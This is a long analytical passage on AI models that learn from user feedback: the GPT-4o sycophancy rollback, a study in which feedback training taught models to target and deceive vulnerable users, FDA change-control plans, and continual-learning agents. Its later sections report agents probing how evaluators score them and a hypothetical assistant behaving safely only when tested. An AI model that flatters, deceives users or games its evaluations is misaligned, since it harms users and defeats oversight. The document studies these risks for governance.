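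Even a careful user may have found it hard to know where the data would go. An undated listing for Cursor in Slack's app directory says that, with Privacy Mode off, data may be used to improve Cursor's features "but never for third-party training". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor more than five weeks later, as Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August. Whether SpaceXAI was a third party while it and Cursor were training the model together depends on their agreement, so the timing doesn't prove that Cursor broke a promise. But someone who relied on the listing could reasonably have been surprised.

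Some Cursor employees had concerns about the partnership. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* dates the discovery of a potential problem to the weeks before SpaceX introduced an AI agent called Grok Bot in August. That month Cursor also launched a code-hosting service, on by default for paid plans, and Constantin (2026) found in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that the company had published no data terms for it.

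Keeping records for training creates a security risk, even if everyone has agreed to it. In October 2026 an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, and copied stored records of coding sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that most of the records dated from 2025 and that all came from sessions with Privacy Mode off, which Cursor was allowed to use for training. The records belonged to fewer than 0.05% of users who had Privacy Mode off.

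A few of the records contained passwords or access keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of the company's internal tools, then used a credential obtained there to plant a malicious extension in Cursor's marketplace. The extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Deleting session records soon after each training step would reduce this danger but make it harder to find out later why a model's behaviour had changed.

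## ChatGPT, April 2025: user ratings as a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it flattered people too much. The company had trained it partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers.

OpenAI trained each new version of GPT-4o separately and tested it before release, rather than updating the model continuously. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. That left far more time for checks than Cursor's five-hour cycle, but the checks still missed the sycophancy.

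### A reward for pleasing people

For each update, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

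The April update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may like an answer for agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

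OpenAI had used people's preferences in training before. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. According to the Journal, some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

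### Five days in April

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

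Changing the prompt was faster because it left the weights alone, but it only reduced the problem. The rollback removed the faulty version completely.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included that one. The company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. Without a test for sycophancy, OpenAI had no good way to choose which version to restore.

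The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version was live for less than a week, so it can't explain harm that continued through the spring and summer.

### Why the update passed its tests

In an A/B test, a company normally assigns users at random to the old or new version, so that the two groups are otherwise alike. The test shows which version does better on the chosen measures. In a staged rollout, the company releases the new version to a growing share of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then everyone, with a check before each increase. This limits how many people a fault can reach.

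OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and compared their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back each day when they used it.

The test result was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judged the model partly by the user approval it had trained the model to earn. Flattery could therefore raise both the reward and the test result. Cursor may have judged Composer in the same way.

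The test may have been large enough to detect psychological harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update doubled that share. With 100,000 users in each group, there would be about 70 cases under the old version and 140 under the new one. The typical chance error in the difference is √(70 + 140), or about 14, so chance would be very unlikely to explain a gap of 70. But OpenAI would have had to count the cases, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

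OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy either. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered harm from malicious users.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the company overruled a specific warning, not just a vague feeling. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the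 users in the test had liked it.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' unease. That is mostly right, but giving every uneasy tester a veto would also block many good updates. OpenAI could have measured what worried the testers, for example by describing 200 terrible business ideas to the old and new versions and counting how often each praised them. Users ran a version of this test themselves after the release. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

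A slower rollout would also have helped. OpenAI took two days to release the update to everyone and two more to recognise the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the company had limited the update to 1% of them over the weekend, five million people could still have complained, and the other 495 million would have kept the old version.

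### When two improvements make things worse

OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the sycophancy when combined.

Here is how that can happen, using an invented quality score on which the old model gets 0:

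| | Without change B | With change B |
|---|---|---|
| Without change A | 0 | +1 |
| With change A | +1 | −1 |

Each change adds 1 by itself, so a developer who had tested them only separately would expect them to add 2 together, but together they subtract 1. The interaction is the difference between the actual and expected results, −1 − 2 = −3. The formula used in chemical plants halves this to −1.5.

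Such a reversal can occur when changes together make a different answer score highest. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main reward and two points higher on user ratings. If only the main reward counts, the frank answer wins by one point. If ratings count for 30% and the main reward for 70%, the frank answer still wins, by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points.

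Now suppose memory lets the model flatter people more personally, which raises the flattering answer's advantage on ratings from two points to three. With no weight on ratings, this makes no difference. With a weight of 30%, the answer's overall advantage becomes 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. Neither memory nor the 30% weight would have done this alone. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so generally.

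Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 models. Developers could instead build six, the full model and five others that each leave out one change. If removing one change makes the sycophancy disappear, developers know to investigate that change, even if it was harmless by itself.

But OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it, so although an interaction may explain why the model became sycophantic, it can't explain why the company failed to notice. If developers had tested all 32 combinations and picked the one with the most thumbs-ups, they might have chosen the most flattering model.

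OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't certain that an interaction between the changes was the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that the company had given too much weight in training to conversations users liked. The two explanations are compatible, because a heavier weight on ratings would also make the other changes more dangerous.

### Learning whom to manipulate

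Five months before the incident, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on user ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The experiments used simulated users, partly because exposing real people to some of the situations would have been unethical.

Their main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, round after round, until the ratings stopped improving. They used 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds:

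- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to pretend that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
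- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It appeared in both Llama and Gemma-2 models, including a Gemma-2 model with 27 billion weights.

Since not every therapy user would realistically reward bad advice, the researchers also tested populations in which only some did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background descriptions and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else. Many of these descriptions implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but the researchers report that the result held without such obvious clues.

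An ordinary A/B test could show this as an improvement. If the 2% of users at greatest risk go from approving of 40% of answers to approving of 90%, and nobody else changes, the overall approval rate rises by 0.02 × 50 = 1 percentage point.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, instead of lying about the ticket, the trained model learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

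Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not distinguish the trained models from the original. When only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful answers, the difference in scores disappeared. Extra safety training sometimes improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores might have thought the training had worked.

These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it. They don't measure how many real people would give such ratings, and the researchers call the advice setup unrealistic. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might be better at resisting bad incentives or at exploiting them, and we can't tell which from these results.

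### Hearts, long chats and regret

Meta tested a similar reward on users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart emoji. They added this prediction, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, to rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They compared the three versions in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

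Hearts increased by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. About one answer in 1,000 normally receives a heart, so even the larger increase meant only about three extra hearts per 10,000 answers. Helpfulness and safety scores fell with both weights, and helpfulness fell further with the larger one.

Too much training on hearts also led the chatbot to keep ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to close a friendly conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to get one. The model that predicted hearts was very accurate. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. The problem was what hearts measured, so better predictions would not have solved it.

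Han and colleagues recommend the smaller weight as a reasonable balance. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week or two later. But satisfied people may both give more hearts and come back more often, so training a model to get more hearts won't necessarily make people more satisfied.

Another Meta team used ratings more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from the preferences of trained reviewers. The team used predictions of thumbs-ups and of whether people would keep chatting only to help select training examples.

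Each version released after the public launch went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of users in each group. Seven of the eight versions increased both how often and how much people chatted. Version 12 barely changed how often they chatted and reduced how much they chatted by 2.9%.

The team had received a warning about version 12. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. Training had produced answers that the reward model overrated. The team now aims for a rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a danger sign. This is a kind of bounded update, because it limits how far a single release can raise the score.

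The next three versions stayed within the limit and did better with users. Three successes are modest evidence, but the check is easy to run, and any company with a reward model could copy it. The check can't show whether longer conversations are good for people, because more chatting was the goal from the start.

User ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude provide more direct evidence on that question. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to analyse more than 500,000 rated conversations. The classifiers flagged conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds had a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

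Ratings were far below average when people had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-written message they regretted. But ratings were above average when people had adopted false beliefs. Asking for a rating later might therefore catch regretted messages, but wouldn't catch false beliefs that people still held.

The people who rate conversations are not a random sample, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Anthropic's preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did better than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and used the model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Filtering people's preferences through other standards seems to remove much of the bias, but it doesn't actively reduce disempowering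 answers.

### Gains that reverse after the test

A short test can also mislead because people change in response to a product. Suppose a search engine shows 10% more advertisements and gets 10% more clicks in a one-week test, so its operators keep the change. If the extra advertisements are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them, and their willingness to click might fall by 12%. Total clicks are then 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of the original level, a loss of about 3%.

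Google found a way to measure this learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes studies that usually lasted about three months. One group of users saw a new arrangement of advertisements while a similar group saw the old one. Both groups then saw the same arrangement, so any remaining difference in their behavior had to come from what they had learned earlier.

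The drawback is that the result comes only at the end. To see the change as it developed, the researchers added a third group, whose members received the new arrangement for one day before other users replaced them. They compared these newcomers with people who had used the arrangement for weeks, which showed how far habits had shifted.

People clicked less after seeing poor advertisements and more after seeing good ones. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) also describes using the long studies to find short-term measures that predicted the eventual effect, so that Google didn't have to wait three months for every decision.

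Such reversals can happen much faster. When Pinterest removed the software that varies what people see in their home feed, users saved more posts on the first day, but the effect had turned negative by the second week, according to a Pinterest article quoted by sysdesign-wiki. A seven-day test might have ended before the reversal.

OpenAI would find long studies harder to fit in. A three-month study would last longer than the average gap between GPT-4o's major updates, so OpenAI would usually release the next version before it had the result. The company could keep a small random group of users on an older version for several months, but it would then learn only the combined effect of several updates.

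It would also need to measure something other than how often people return. Google could simply compare clicks, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day may be getting valuable help or becoming dependent on it. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean that more use is poor evidence of benefit.

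### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give testers' judgement more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, it said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

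OpenAI later began to measure sycophancy in live A/B tests, which it had failed to do in April. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page of benchmark results, lists preliminary figures for GPT-5's main model that show sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Its safety review for GPT-5.1 included tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with users who might be experiencing delusions or mania.

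These are OpenAI's own measurements, but outsiders also saw an improvement. Stanford University psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

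That December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting about the memo and takes the phrase to mean pursuing engagement even if sycophancy increases. It could also mean learning which ratings to ignore.

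## Medicines and medical software: ranges of change approved in advance

Regulators approve a medicine's manufacturing process along with the drug, so a drug company often needs permission to change that process, whereas OpenAI needed no one's permission to release its April update. If every adjustment requires another application, the drug company has little reason to look for better settings.

Regulators have offered a way round this since 2006. The current edition of an internationally agreed text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), allows a company to propose a design space, a range of combinations of settings and material properties that the company has shown to give a good product. Once the regulator approves the range, working within it "is not considered as a change". Moving outside it is a change and normally means going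 back to the regulator.

### Two settings at once

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* gives the example of a machine that blends powder for tablets. A company could register a fixed speed of 20 revolutions per minute and a fixed time of 20 minutes. With a design space, it could instead register ranges of 10–20 revolutions per minute and 15–25 minutes, and use any combination within them.

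To justify a range like that, the company has to test the settings together. Suppose that a certain powder needs between 200 and 450 turns of the blender. With fewer, the drug is unevenly spread, and with more, the tablets dissolve too slowly. The number of turns is the speed multiplied by the time:

| Speed (turns per minute) | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
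| 15 | 225 | 300 | 375 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | 500 |

A company that varied only the speed, keeping the time at 20 minutes, would get good tablets at every speed. If it then varied only the time, keeping the speed at 15 turns per minute, it would also get good tablets at every time. But the slowest speed with the shortest time gives too few turns, and the fastest speed with the longest time gives too many. For this reason, a set of separately tested ranges does not count as a design space under Q8.

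The company could register the formula, 200 ≤ speed × time ≤ 450. That gives it the most freedom, but the permitted time then depends on the speed. Or it could register a smaller rectangle within those limits, such as 12–18 turns per minute for 17–25 minutes, where every combination gives between 204 and 450 turns. Operators would find the rectangle easier to follow.

This rectangle has almost no back-off, because one corner is exactly at the limit. Companies can register a design space without first finding the point where their product fails, so an approved range may have a wide margin or hardly any.

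Within a design space, workers could run Evolutionary Operation without asking the regulator about each step, and Torbeck named Q8 among the changes that might create an opportunity to use the method. But the company must do a lot of experimenting before it can get the range approved. It may do this on small equipment if it can justify applying the results to the full-size plant. If the live trials later suggest a better setting outside the range, the company needs a new approval to use it.

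Design spaces are optional. The European Medicines Agency's text contrasts a minimal approach, in which the process is fixed, with an enhanced one, in which companies can adjust the process within a design space. It places typical practice somewhere between the two, which doesn't show how many factories have a design space or ever adjust their process within one. In 2012, six years after Q8 took effect, Torbeck still described Evolutionary Operation as a neglected tool.

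### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so significant changes generally require a new submission. In 2019 FDA proposed letting companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again.

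The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year. FDA's December 2024 edition, which has the same title, explains the three parts of a plan in detail:

1. **Description of modifications.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes and links each one to a test. It might retrain the software on new data, accept images from another make of scanner, or extend the device to a group of patients for whom it previously had too little data. The device must keep its original intended use.
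2. **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, and does not release one that fails.
3. **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

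The third part covers the kind of interaction OpenAI suspected in its April update. The guidance is only advice, but the plan is binding once FDA authorises it. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling the device illegally, and FDA can seize the device.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the company retrain the monitor to reduce false alarms and release the new version if tests show that it detects real emergencies about as well as the original did. In a second scenario, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. That could be very valuable, but the company needs a new submission before it can add prediction to the device's approved uses, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

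### One authorised update

Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which can also use a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The researchers include staff of IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

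They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (sensitivity) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared (specificity) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by as much as 10 points. Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Version 2 gave the right answer for three more of the 83 patients with the disease and three more of the 217 without it, but both intervals include zero, so the results don't establish that it is better.

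The company had set the 10-point margin in advance, based on the uncertainty in version 1's results. That is wide for a starting figure of 41%, because in a large enough trial a version that found only 32% of cases could have passed.

The update has a good fallback. Lung capacity data was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, and for them the software used version 1, which FDA had already reviewed. Trane's engineers had a similar fallback when they could return a building to its ordinary controller.

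Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets easier cases. But a company that keeps testing on the same patients can gradually tailor its software to them, even if it never trains on their scans. FDA asks companies that reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

### Updates without human approval

FDA's guidance also covers devices that update themselves automatically, including ones that learn continuously from new data. FDA says it will consider plans for such updates, based on the device's risks and the agency's experience with similar plans, but it doesn't promise to authorise them. It suggests that companies set clear boundaries on what an automatic update can change and discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

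FDA also recommends that a company state how often it expects to update the device, which could be once a year or continuously, and whether every copy will get the same changes. If each hospital's copy adapts to that hospital's patients, it could become more accurate there. But the company would have to monitor many versions, each with fewer patients whose results could reveal a problem.

The guidance doesn't limit how quickly software can be updated, but testing may limit it in practice. Cursor can see within an hour whether a programmer kept an edit, but in the Fibresolve study, doctors had examined surgical tissue from nearly 95% of the patients to help diagnose them. Collecting a new group of such patients for every update would take far longer than retraining the software.

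FDA's suggested questions for companies include whether they will have criteria for rolling back an update and whether users will be able to decline one. These are good questions to ask before the first update, but they are not requirements, so a plan could leave users with no way to stay on an older version.

### How many devices have plans

Few companies have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

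A separate count for 2024 alone, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The totals suggest that the two counts covered different sets of devices, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to barriers not yet identified. Some companies may have had no significant change in mind, while others may have found it hard to describe a future improvement precisely enough to get it approved.

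The public can't always see what a plan allows. Of the 43 devices, 72% had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Where there was a notification plan, companies most often intended to notify users through changes to the label or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss. Only a third planned to show a notice in the software.

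### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar idea for high-risk AI, a category that includes systems that select job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

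Article 43 applies this to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider can therefore get a range of behaviour approved instead of a single version, much as a drug company can with a design space.

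Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose a recruitment system learns from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it wrongly rejects applicants from one town, nobody from that town gets hired, and the system never receives evidence of its mistake. FDA's guidance includes questions for companies about bias in new data, which partly overlaps with this requirement, but the Act specifically covers bias that arises through feedback loops.

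The FDA reviews each change plan itself. In Europe, an independent body assesses medical devices that count as high-risk, but most providers of stand-alone systems, including recruitment systems, can do the assessment themselves. Such a provider could be the only one to judge whether its planned range of changes is too wide.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Europe therefore has no record yet of how regulators treat a plan for continued learning.

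### Changes nobody planned

A company can get advance approval only for changes it can describe, and some of the most useful discoveries are surprises. FDA considers most changes to what a device is for too difficult to assess in advance, so the company should submit the new use for review, as in the example of the hospital monitor.

Supporters compare the plans with the older practice of approving one fixed version. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on principles for using them, presents the plans as a way to refine software with real-world data without repeated approvals. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper by the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that patients would wait longer for improvements without such plans. This is a strong argument for routine retraining, where a company can say exactly what it will do, but it gives less support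 to open-ended learning, where nobody knows in advance what the software will learn.

### Small steps that add up

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* also raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed. Like Cursor's models, a device could get slightly worse with each update and still pass every comparison with the previous version.

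FDA also asks for a comparison with the original version, which guards against this, but only for what the company measures. A device could keep the same overall sensitivity while becoming worse for one group of patients and better for another, so FDA asks companies to test high-risk groups separately.

The baseline for comparison can also change. Many devices reach the market because FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an older device. The comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. But if FDA later clears the modified version in a new submission, that version can become the baseline for other devices. Losses could then accumulate over several generations, though FDA would have a chance to notice them at each one.

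Testing an update against the original version can establish only that the update is about as good as the original, whose own benefit to patients may be unproven. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The other devices may still help patients, since a more accurate diagnosis often does.

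### Agents without a single intended use

Doctors use Fibresolve to answer one question, and they can eventually find out whether the answer was right. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then edit a company's database, so it has no single intended use to stay within, and no single figure can serve as its pass mark.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that models that learn from their users would also undermine other rules. Some laws apply to models based on how much computing was used to train them, but a model could gain abilities after that training ended. An audit before release would not cover what the model learned later. If each user's copy learned separately, there could be as many models to check as there were users.

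Responsibility would become harder to assign too. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then gradually and unintentionally trains it to discriminate illegally through everyday use. The insurance agent probably knows much less than the developer about how to detect or prevent this.

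Regulators could respond by monitoring models continuously, examining individual copies, or restricting how developers let their models change. The last option is closest to a predetermined change plan. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could seriously invade users' privacy, and thinks the right approach will depend on details of the technology that nobody knows yet.

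FDA could also approve an agent's uses one at a time. It already regulates software by function, meaning a distinct purpose of a product, so a company could in principle get a change plan approved for an agent's reading of heart traces without one for its travel booking. But the two functions share weights, so an update could affect both, and the company would have to retest the medical function after every update, even one meant to improve travel booking.

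FDA is still working out how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for comments on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's proposal to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants FDA to refine it. These two measures would help a regulator decide how strict to be with an agent, but not which changes to the agent's behaviour to allow in advance.

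## Agents that keep learning: drift, memory and safety tests that expire

An AI agent that trains on its own work changes slightly with every update, whereas a reactor is still the same reactor after engineers raise its temperature. Fish stocks change too, but copies of an agent can pass on what they learn to each other far faster than changes in one river's fish can spread to other rivers.

An agent can also study the people who test it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a group of OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluators scored them. Cursor's Composer gained reward from flaws in its scoring without having to look for them, whereas an agent that knows the scoring rules could aim for a good score directly. Unlike engineers testing a reactor, people who test agents can't assume that the system behaves the same way when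 no one is testing it.

### Why a safety test expires

Safety testers normally examine a model with fixed weights, and their results apply until the developer releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain what happens if the weights keep changing. CodeBot passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. It then learns from users' reactions for six months.

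During that time, security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for good reasons, and CodeBot gets better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from their satisfaction learns to give in to objections, including those from the few users who intend harm. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and be more careful only when answering them. The original test report describes CodeBot as it was before this learning, and that version is no longer in use.

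CodeBot's safety training wouldn't necessarily prevent any of this, because the updates change the same weights that store it. The article was a warning about the future, and in January 2026 its author thought the leading models were still some way from continual learning at scale. But in 2025 Cursor was already retraining Tab, a smaller model, every two hours.

Developers could test the model again after every update, but Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current tests are too expensive to run continually, and that a model that keeps taking the same tests may adapt to them. Developers can reduce this adaptation by switching off learning during tests and keeping the results out of the training data. They would also need to keep some questions secret, because users may post the others online or paste them into a chat.

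### How small changes add up

Suppose an agent refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a test, and its developer blocks any update that lowers this figure by more than one percentage point from the previous version. Each update lowers it by 0.2 points, so every update passes. After 100 updates the agent refuses only

95 − 100 × 0.2 = 75%

of harmful requests, and it goes along with five times as many as before. At four updates a day, this takes 25 days.

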